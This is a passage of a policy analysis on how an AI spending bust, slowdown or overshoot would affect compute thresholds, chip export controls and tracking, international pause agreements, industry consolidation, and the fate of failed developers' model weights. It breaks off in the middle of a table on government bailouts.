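Because these failures differ, a law could reduce them by combining a compute threshold with rules based on company size. Developers above a low compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and run basic tests. The law's expensive duties would then depend on the test results and the company's size. The low threshold would cover a start-up without revenue, and the company rules would cover a large developer that kept its training runs small.

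A threshold of 10^25 FLOP looks safer than 10^26 for the low threshold. In the two-year example, if spending kept growing fast, 10^25 would cover about 36 new models a year and 10^26 would cover 21, so the regulator would have 15 extra notifications to read. If spending slowed, 10^25 would cover about 20 models and 10^26 would cover five. The 15 models missed at 10^26 could each be as capable as today's largest if efficiency had grown threefold a year. A regulator can handle unnecessary notifications by hiring staff or shortening its forms, but it may not learn about a missed model until the model has caused harm.

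## Which other controls on AI chips and data centres would grow stronger or weaker?

Besides training-compute thresholds, which apply to models, there are controls on chips, the data centres that house them and the cloud companies that rent them out. Most of these controls work best when chips are scarce, because a seller with more orders than chips can refuse a suspicious customer without losing much revenue. A bust would therefore weaken several of them just as compute became cheap. International agreements to limit AI development are a partial exception, since slower growth in compute gives each country more time to detect cheating by a rival.

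### Why chips can be controlled

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make compute easier to govern than other inputs to AI:

- **Detectability.** Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
- **Excludability.** Chips are physical objects, so a seller or a government can keep them from someone. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold.
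- **Quantifiability.** People can measure, report and verify how much computing power a site has.
- **Concentrated supply.** A few companies dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the machines that print the finest circuits.

Spending has little effect on the last two. A chip's speed doesn't change with the market, and a crash wouldn't create new rivals to the few companies that can make advanced chips. The first two depend on spending more. The 29,000 H100s needed to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days would draw about 40 megawatts with their cooling, which is hard to hide. In a warehouse, the same chips draw no power, so they can't be detected that way. Amazon already stores billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips that it lacks the power to run, according to a Business Insider report relayed in The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech's Big Plans*.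 Excludability depends on whether sellers can afford to turn customers away.

Concentrated supply also gives governments leverage only over new chips. In the hypothetical industry described earlier, spending on trend adds 8 units of compute in the fourth year, and a condition on every sale that year would cover 53% of the stock at year's end. If spending halves, the industry adds 2.8 units, and the same condition would cover only 29%. Governments that want to track chips therefore have good reason to start while companies are still buying heavily.

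### Export controls when chips go unsold

The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad requires some chip suppliers to get an export licence, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A supplier needs one if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many H100s would take more than ten years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model.

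The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a US company. It can also apply to chips already installed, since a foreign data centre needs authorisation if it starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale doubts that the Commerce Department has the legal authority for all of this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that a bill to grant that authority passed the House in January but has stalled in the Senate.

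A bust would give chip makers a stronger motive to fight export bans. Suppose a Chinese buyer offers $40,000 for a chip. During a shortage, another customer will pay $38,000, so obeying a ban costs the seller $2,000. In a glut, the next-best offer may be only $15,000, so the ban costs $25,000. A seller with a large stock of unsold chips would lose that much on each one, which would justify spending heavily on lobbying.

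Nvidia lobbied hard even when its chips were scarce. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and Republican senators in December 2025 to argue for sales to China (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). The same day, Bloomberg reported that Congress would drop limits on chip exports from the annual defence bill. Six senators from both parties responded with a bill to block sales of better chips to China for at least 30 months (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China*, 2025). Trump soon announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200.

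The government can have a financial interest in exports too. Under a deal announced in August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Trump has reportedly discussed with aides taking a government stake in Nvidia, which would add to that interest.

Politics could still lead to tighter controls. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that the United States might respond to a crash with new export controls, to stop rivals from gaining ground. The November 2026 rule came while AI shares and some chip rental prices were falling. Two weeks later, senators from both parties attacked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang over smuggling at a Senate Banking Committee hearing (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang acknowledged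 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. A scandal on this scale can outweigh lobbying, at least for a while.

After a bust, the US government might well keep strict rules for China and loosen them for other countries. It has already authorised up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, and Nvidia and its partners plan to install more than 200,000 in Israel by 2030, according to The Capitalist. Such sales would help clear unsold stock without openly loosening the rules for China, but inspectors would have chips to check in more countries.

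In an overshoot, domestic customers would buy nearly all the chips, so export limits would cost sellers little, but smuggling would be more profitable. In October 2026, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips reportedly cost nearly five times as much in China as elsewhere (TechRadar, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A slowdown would change less than either extreme, provided it came from scarce financing or electricity rather than weak demand.

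### Resold chips and cloud companies short of money

Some neoclouds would fail in a bust, and their lenders would sell the chips. If 200 buyers each took 500 of one company's 100,000 chips, inspectors would have 200 owners to find instead of one. A buyer with 500 chips could not easily train a frontier model but could run existing models, including for harmful purposes.

This has already happened on a small scale in China. In April 2025, some Chinese data centres were using less than 20% of their capacity but needed more than 70% to make a profit. They removed their Nvidia graphics cards, refurbished them and sold them, partly to repay the loans they had used to buy them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*. They sold the cards even though US restrictions made them hard to replace, because the debts were due.

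Export controls can themselves cause such sales. After the November rule, Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop shipping its servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026). Lenders paused a $480 million loan for chips meant to serve ByteDance, and a $6.6 billion loan to a larger data-centre company came under review. Unusually many installed B300s then appeared on the second-hand market. Many were going to Western buyers, whom regulators can supervise more easily. But when a rule leaves operators with debts and no tenants, they also have a reason to ask fewer questions about the next customer.

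Nvidia had already put pressure on the same companies over the summer, when it told foreign cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China, according to TechRadar. A neocloud that earns $60 of every $100 from Chinese customers and $40 from everyone else could keep at most $38 of its Chinese business, so its revenue would fall by 22%. If loan payments and running costs take $80 of every $100 it used to earn, compliance would leave it unable to cover those costs unless it found new customers. It could find them quickly during a shortage of computing capacity, but one Singapore-based provider said that finding new customers outside the United States had already become difficult.

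Customer checks depend on these companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that, under the new rule, suppliers are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and that a data centre's refusal to provide enough information counts as a warning sign. Access through an intermediary also counts. A distressed provider has less reason to check customers closely, because an honest answer could mean losing the customer that keeps it in business. The threat of losing future chip supplies is also a weak deterrent for a company that can't afford new chips.

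However, a bust would probably leave most chips with fewer, larger companies. Industry executives expect only seven to ten of the hundreds of neoclouds to survive, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Bounce Overnight After Brutal Week*. Microsoft is already cutting its list of neocloud suppliers to a few, as Waters noted. A large company has compliance staff, many other customers and a lot to lose from a sanctions case. Regulators could also inspect ten companies far more thoroughly than several hundred.

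The two effects would probably come one after the other. In the first year or so, distressed companies would accept questionable customers and lenders would sell chips quickly. Later, the surviving companies would own most of the capacity, and checks would improve. Chips that had already left large sites would remain untracked, and even a small share of the world's chips could add to the risk of misuse. Regulators could lose track of fewer chips by requiring bankruptcy administrators and lenders to register every buyer.

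### Can Nvidia keep track of its chips?

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, according to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

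The software runs on the customer's machines and estimates a chip's location partly from how long messages take to travel across the network, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of contacting it, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. This can confirm that a chip is in the right region, but not who is using it.

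Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That many H100s would be enough for only three or four training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a provider that ignores it.

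Nvidia's main leverage is its control over supply. In early November, it required tracking only from Southeast Asian providers that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. That access is valuable while customers are waiting for chips, and would be more valuable in an overshoot. In a bust, anyone could buy chips without partner status, and someone who bought them from a lender might have no contract with Nvidia. A legal duty that stayed with the chip through each sale would be more effective in those conditions. Some US lawmakers have proposed building tracking into the hardware, which Nvidia has resisted.

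A slowdown would have a milder effect. Nvidia would keep some leverage but sell fewer new chips with tracking terms, so older, untracked chips would make up a larger share of all chips for longer.

### Registers of large clusters and limits on building

Governments are also starting to ask where large groups of chips are. The November rule requires suppliers to file monthly reports when they use its exemption for US companies in the five listed countries. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

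A register like this would work best in a slowdown, because officials would have fewer new sites to add and their information would stay accurate for longer. An overshoot would give them more work, but very large sites are hard to miss. SpaceX, for example, plans to generate its own electricity for a data centre in Texas, but its air-quality permit application still revealed about 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells.

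A bust could make a register of AI chips or data centres inaccurate within months. Insolvent owners might stop filing reports, buyers might move the chips, and idle sites would use too little power to stand out. If the register listed only sites, officials would lose track of the chips as soon as someone moved them. A list of individual chips and their owners would be more useful, though more expensive to maintain.

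Limits on data-centre construction slow the growth of compute directly, but they affect only capacity that companies still want to build. SemiAnalysis expects new data-centre capacity outside China to reach 51 gigawatts in 2027, about twice the 2026 figure, and three-quarters of the projects are already under construction. A moratorium that spared existing projects would therefore have most of its effect in 2028 or later.

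A limit on new data centre sites would block the most construction in an overshoot, and companies would build more in places without one. It would block less in a slowdown and almost nothing in a bust. Local governments might even repeal it to attract investors. The limit would also make finished sites more valuable, which would help the companies that already owned them.

### How long could an international pause last?

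Two rival countries might agree to stop developing more capable AI and to inspect each other's chips and data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, both countries' installed compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats late can use more compute for secret research than one that cheats at the start.

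The argument has three steps:

1. **Research speeds up with the square root of compute.** Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research. The pace that a secret programme could reach therefore doubles every 12 months.
2. **The follower could catch up faster as the pause goes on.** It advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's methods, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. A secret programme that began on the first day would need 12 months to draw level with the paused leader. It would need 8.61 months if it began a year later and 5.74 months if it began after two years.
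3. **Both countries must think that monitoring is worth its cost.** If inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). With Gan's assumed payoffs, cheating stops being attractive when *m* × *w* reaches 0.383, and neither country will pay for an *m* above 0.0556. The leader must therefore have at least 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months to respond.

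The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost each country more than it gained from the agreement. Gan finds that catch-up time would cross this threshold at month 10.9 if an overshoot made compute double every three months.

A slowdown would have the opposite effect. The second row below is an illustration that changes only Gan's assumed doubling time.

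| Compute doubles every | Catch-up time at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months | Falls below 6.89 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (Gan) | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months | month 18.9 |
| 12 months (illustration) | 13.3 months | 11.3 months | 9.4 months | about month 42 |

With the slower growth, monitoring would stay affordable for the whole 36-month pause. From about month 27, a secret programme could not catch up before the leader's planned restart. An agreement between countries with equal capability and compute would hold for less time. If a secret lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress were decisive, the agreement would hold until month 12.4 in Gan's model and about month 21.9 with the longer doubling time.

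These dates are far too uncertain to justify the decimals. Gan assumed, without evidence, how much countries value survival and control. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive, although in its main example the leader would restart and still reach the final level of capability first. Deterrence in the model is weak protection, because at the minimum level of monitoring a secret programme would escape timely detection 68% of the time.

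The cost of monitoring matters as much as the growth of compute. If it halved, the agreement would last until at least month 31.8. If it rose by more than about 74%, neither country could afford enough monitoring even on the first day. Slower compute growth would not help, because Gan fixes the time available to catch a cheating leader at 12 months. A bust that scattered chips among hundreds of new owners could plausibly raise costs that much. Counting and registering chips before a downturn would therefore make sense, even if no agreement were close.

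Gan's model also suggests that export controls would have only a modest effect. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time by 1.3 months, while halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's methods adds 2.9 months. The comparison depends on an assumed six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time, which imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. If that is roughly right, protecting algorithms from theft would slow the follower more than restricting chips would.

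### The controls in each scenario

| Control | Slowdown | Bust | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Little change while chips stay scarce, weaker if demand fails | Probably looser outside China, uncertain for China | Cheaper for sellers to obey, but smuggling pays more |
| Chip-location checks | Spread more slowly | Weaker, as Nvidia loses leverage and lenders resell chips | Stronger, if sellers attach them to new chips |
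| Customer checks by cloud providers | Weaker at indebted neoclouds | Much weaker at first, then stronger as large companies take over | Stronger, with more customers to check |
| Reporting of large clusters | Stronger, as records stay accurate for longer | Weaker until the chips have settled owners | More work, but large sites are easy to find |
| Limits on data-centre construction | Less effect | Almost no effect | Most effect, with more building elsewhere |
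| International limits on compute | Can last longer | Can last longer only if inspectors keep track of the chips | Fail sooner |

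## Would fewer surviving AI companies make safety easier or harder?

A long shortage of capital would probably bankrupt some AI companies and force others to sell to richer ones. Regulators would have fewer companies to inspect, and the survivors might feel less pressure to rush. But the survivors would also hold more power, and outsiders would find it harder to check them. Their caution would depend less on how many survived than on which ones did and how closely matched they were.

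### Who could survive a long shortage of capital?

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can pay for AI research from their other businesses. Three of the four currently spend more cash than they bring in, mainly because they have chosen to build so quickly. They could slow down and still keep their AI labs open. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to fund them. xAI is in between, because it belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June.

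Anthropic can now go longer without raising more money. In November it completed the largest share sale in history, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale was worth $107.3 billion, including a $26 billion private placement with investors such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. About $2 billion of the shares were sold by Anthropic's founders, leaving about $105 billion for the company. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion. Adjusted profit leaves out some costs, and Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* cites a leaked prospectus showing a net loss of $42 billion for 2025.

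Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of the year. At that rate, $105 billion would pay for almost six years of computing even if the company had no revenue. But this spending had roughly quadrupled from a year earlier, and if it kept growing that fast, the money would last about a year. Anthropic could therefore survive a long shortage of capital only if it slowed its expansion.

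OpenAI is in a weaker position. It could burn through $45 billion of cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's figures, cited in Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?*. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also lowered the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, which would cover a little over five months at this year's rate. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, but AktienCheck's *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026) puts its data-centre commitments at more than $750 billion up to 2030. Spread evenly over four years, they would cost about $190 billion a year, nearly four times OpenAI's current annualised revenue. By 4 December, the company had announced no cuts.

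Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September, while the Wall Street Journal put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. The two figures measure different things, so they are not evidence that revenue fell by $20 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told investors its September figure was almost $50 billion. The higher number came mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which, unlike OpenAI, counts sales through cloud partners such as Amazon. Business Today adds that investors had applied 70% growth to a $40 billion figure from August. By OpenAI's own method, revenue was flat for two months and ended nearly 20% below plan.

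| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April–June 2026 | $11.5bn | $6.7bn |
| Annualised revenue | $81bn (31 October) | about $50bn (end of November) |
| Counts sales through cloud partners | Yes | No |
| Latest funding | $107.3bn sold in November | $20bn sought in December |

The difference in method also makes it hard to tell which company is larger. Reuters reported that cloud partners accounted for half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If they still do, OpenAI's method would leave out about $40 billion of Anthropic's $81 billion. The trends are easier to compare. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October, while OpenAI's barely changed.

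Neoclouds would probably fail before either of them. The premium investors demand for default risk rose in three months by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave and 1.78 points for Oracle, Világgazdaság reported. On $10 billion of new debt, CoreWeave's increase would add $557 million a year in interest. On 4 December, after the news about OpenAI, one of its customers, CoreWeave's shares fell 12%, while Anthropic's rose 4%. A neocloud's failure would not directly reduce the number of frontier developers, but it would hurt those that rent its chips.

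On this evidence, the four hyperscalers and Anthropic look most likely to survive as independent developers. OpenAI's models and staff would probably survive too, but perhaps under another owner or with government help.

### A model of the race to be first

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how competition affects safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first AI system powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

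Each team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ.

1. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*), where *s* is the leader's safety level.
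2. To win instead, the follower must lower its own safety level to just under *s* − Δ. It can then expect almost *s* − Δ.
3. Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ > *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore can't set its safety level above Δ/*e* without tempting the follower to take even fewer precautions and overtake it. If the leader is ahead by at least *e*, it can take every precaution and still win.

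For example, let *e* be 0.5, and let teams A, B and C have capabilities of 2.0, 1.7 and 1.5.

| What happens (illustrative) | Teams left | Lead | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| C fails | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| B fails | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| A fails | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C merge and reach 1.9 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
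| A fourth team enters at 1.95 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |

Four of these cases leave two teams, but the chance of disaster in those four ranges from 0% to 80%. Losing a distant third team doesn't change the risk, losing the runner-up lowers it, and a merger that brings the followers close to the leader raises it a lot. A rich company could have the same effect as that merger if it rescued a struggling developer and gave it all the chips it wanted.

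Extra teams raise the danger on average because they tend to narrow the leading team's lead over the second. If teams' capabilities fall at random within a range of width μ, the expected lead among *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1), so going from five teams to two doubles it from μ/6 to μ/3.

The result can reverse when each team knows only its own capability. A team's best safety level is then *c* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 56% with two teams and 72% with five. If capabilities range from 0 to 6, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, the chance is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. The best of five teams is more likely to be highly skilled than the best of two, and a highly skilled team can be confident of winning with full precautions.

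In the model, a single remaining team would take every precaution, because precautions only slow it down and it has no rival to beat. A real monopolist would still have creditors, impatient customers and perhaps a foreign rival pushing it to move fast. The model also has a single finish line, while real developers release a series of AI systems and can learn from accidents along the way.

### Did developers behave this way in 2026?

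In the autumn, leading AI developers began asking for the race to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *An Alien Mind* (6 September) that voluntary slowdowns should become common until the industry has safety standards. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives who thought they couldn't safely slow down alone. This fits the model well, since a developer that fears being overtaken would want limits that also bind its rivals.

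*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps the following weekend. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk supported the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. President Trump and Chinese officials rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

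On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until researchers could monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. OpenAI published its own measurements on a logarithmic scale, with GPT-4 at about 0.91 and recent models below 0.8. It expects major new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be (Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). The measure also has a large loophole, which Pachocki acknowledged, because letting a model reason for longer makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity.

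In the race model, publishing these measurements makes disaster more likely. In the two-team example with capabilities between 0 and 6, the chance of disaster rises from about 2% to 8% if the teams can see each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. Pachocki conceded that publishing the figures would help competitors but thought shared safety standards were more urgent. He may well be right, since developers can't enforce a common limit if they hide how close they are to it.

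Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence than these proposals because the company gave something up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic was already taking. The company had moved the start of its next big training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and was assigning more than 100 additional employees to safety and security (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a more capable new model to help develop the next one (IANS, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*). Amodei wants the industry to start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

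Leading US developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. In the model, a leader with some room to spare behaves roughly this way. But Anthropic had released new models on 9 November and continued its smaller research projects, so the immediate commercial cost was limited. Outsiders also can't easily check what happens during the delay. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

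### Does financial strain make restraint cheaper?

Slower development could raise Anthropic's profits. Only 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying users, according to Világgazdaság. The other 73%, about $6.5 billion, went on uses including training, research and free users. Cutting this spending by a quarter would have saved $1.6 billion, as much as the company's adjusted operating profit. The gain would last only while customers kept paying for the older models, which they would be less likely to do if competitors kept releasing better ones.

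OpenAI has less room for restraint because it needs new investors, who want to see growth. In the autumn it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding that the model did not meet its safety standards. Its revenue then stayed flat and it missed its target, which The Wall Street Journal attributed to weaker demand. There is no direct evidence that withholding the model caused the shortfall, but a company that has to explain a missed target to investors will find it harder to withhold the next model. Altman also said in September that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns. Anthropic raised money by going public two months later, and OpenAI gave up that source of funds by waiting.

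In the race model, a company close to bankruptcy behaves like a team with high enmity, because losing could end the company. If enmity (*e*) rises from 0.5 to 1 while the leader is ahead by 0.3, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%. A desperate follower can therefore make a well-funded leader less careful too. The danger would probably be greatest while several developers were short of money but none had yet failed.

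Calls for restraint can add to the financial strain on weaker AI companies. AI and chip shares fell after the September calls, although chip shares soon recovered. A lasting fall would make it harder for neoclouds and less established developers to raise money, while a company that had already sold its shares would lose less. Critics can reasonably see self-interest in Anthropic's proposals. The company announced the training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised the money. But Amodei first called for a slowdown two months before the share sale, when a fall in AI shares could have cost his company billions.

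### What a more concentrated industry would lose

In March 2026, the White House official Ryan Baasch said the United States had "at least five frontier AI labs" and that concentration didn't seem to be a problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). By September, Alberto thought two companies dominated the frontier. If only two or three developers survived, a government might depend on one of them for cyber defence or military planning, and could not then easily shut that company down for breaking safety rules.

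Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting a company that is winning the race decide how fast everyone should go. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues similarly and adds that expensive safety rules would keep new competitors out. The second objection has some merit, since a start-up can't afford as many compliance staff as Anthropic. Rules that apply only to the largest developers would avoid much of the problem.

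Competition also creates some of the pressure on companies to behave well. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He claims that other companies then become more interested in those practices. This works only if recruits have other offers. With fewer employers, researchers who objected to their company's conduct would find it harder to leave or to start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Outside evaluators would also depend more on each client. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. An evaluator with only two or three possible clients would be reluctant to lose one that paid so much.

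Consolidation also changes the chances that at least one AI system, or every system, is flawed. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of releasing a system with a serious hidden flaw, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance that at least one releases a flawed system is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, and the chance that all five do is 0.001%. With a single developer, both chances are 10%. Fewer developers are therefore better when one flawed system is enough to cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, but more are better when people need a sound system to catch another's mistakes or take over from it. Real developers use similar methods and data, so their mistakes are already partly correlated, and consolidation would make less difference than in this example.

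### Competition law and a joint slowdown

Developers that agreed to slow down together could break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among rivals not to build better models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output, which courts treat harshly. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety.

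Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei also admits that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Sharing safety research or test results carries less legal risk, especially if developers don't exchange prices or product plans. In February 2026, the US antitrust agencies opened an inquiry into collaboration among competitors. An article in Lawfare proposes safe harbours, which would protect approved safety cooperation from prosecution. Until Congress or the agencies act, fear of a lawsuit could deter even lawful agreements, though a company can still slow down alone, as Anthropic did.

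Mergers face competition law too, but US law has a narrow defence for buying a failing company. The buyer must show that the company would otherwise collapse, that it has little prospect of reorganising in bankruptcy, and that the company has tried and failed to find a buyer that would harm competition less. In a bust, a rich developer might therefore find it easier to buy a collapsing rival than to agree with a healthy one to slow down.

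### What happens to a failed developer's models and staff

If one company buys all of another's shares, the purchased company keeps its contracts and legal duties, but the new owner can replace its board and rewrite any voluntary safety policy. A buyer that buys only the assets can usually take the model weights without taking on most of the obligations.

A buyer can also hire a company's staff without acquiring the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection AI, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. It reportedly paid the start-up about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection stayed in business and kept its model weights, but few of the people who had built them remained. If this happened to a frontier developer, the company could be left with dangerous weights and too few staff to protect them.

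When a US company goes bankrupt, its property, including its trade secrets, becomes part of an estate that its managers or a trustee must run for the creditors' benefit. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the managers or trustee sell assets with a judge's approval, often free of earlier claims. Section 365 lets them abandon many unfinished contracts, so an outside evaluator with a five-year agreement could be left with only a claim for damages. A published promise to test models is often not backed by a contract, and a buyer would not automatically inherit it.

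Public safety laws don't stop applying in bankruptcy. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that a trustee could not abandon property contaminated with toxic waste in violation of state laws that protected the public from identified hazards. A regulator could try to extend this reasoning to dangerous model weights, but it would need a law that clearly treated them as a hazard. The federal government can also block a foreign buyer on national security grounds.

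The closest precedent for selling sensitive data in bankruptcy may be the case of 23andMe, a genetic testing company that filed in March 2025. The court appointed an ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect customers' privacy. A nonprofit led by the company's co-founder then bought nearly all of the business for $305 million and promised to keep its privacy policies. Congress created the ombudsman role to protect personal data, and the Bankruptcy Code has no equivalent for model weights. Judges usually approve the highest or otherwise best offer, which gives them some room to prefer a safer buyer, but no settled rule requires it.

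A neocloud's bankruptcy could expose a developer's model weights even if the developer was financially healthy. The developer would still own the weights, but copies might remain on servers that lenders wanted to sell quickly. Developers can reduce this risk by encrypting the weights and keeping the keys themselves. To prepare for a developer's own failure, regulators could require it to file a plan like the "living wills" that large US banks must file, naming who would guard the weights and who would pay for it.

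## What would follow if governments rescued overbuilt AI infrastructure?

If AI companies or their lenders could not pay for the capacity they had built, a government could take on some of the loss. That would keep data centres running and limit the damage to banks and pension funds. A rescue could also shorten the slowdown and any extra time it allowed for safety research, but it would give the government an unusual chance to demand safety measures in return. Officials' leverage would depend on the form of help, because some forms would mostly give them a reason to be lenient with the companies.

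### Forms of support and who bears the loss

After the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, the law professor Cheryl Block classified bailouts as overt or covert. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer explain in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that overt bailouts include cash and credit guarantees, while covert ones help through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition.

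| Form | What the government does | Who loses if a data centre fails |
|---|---|---|
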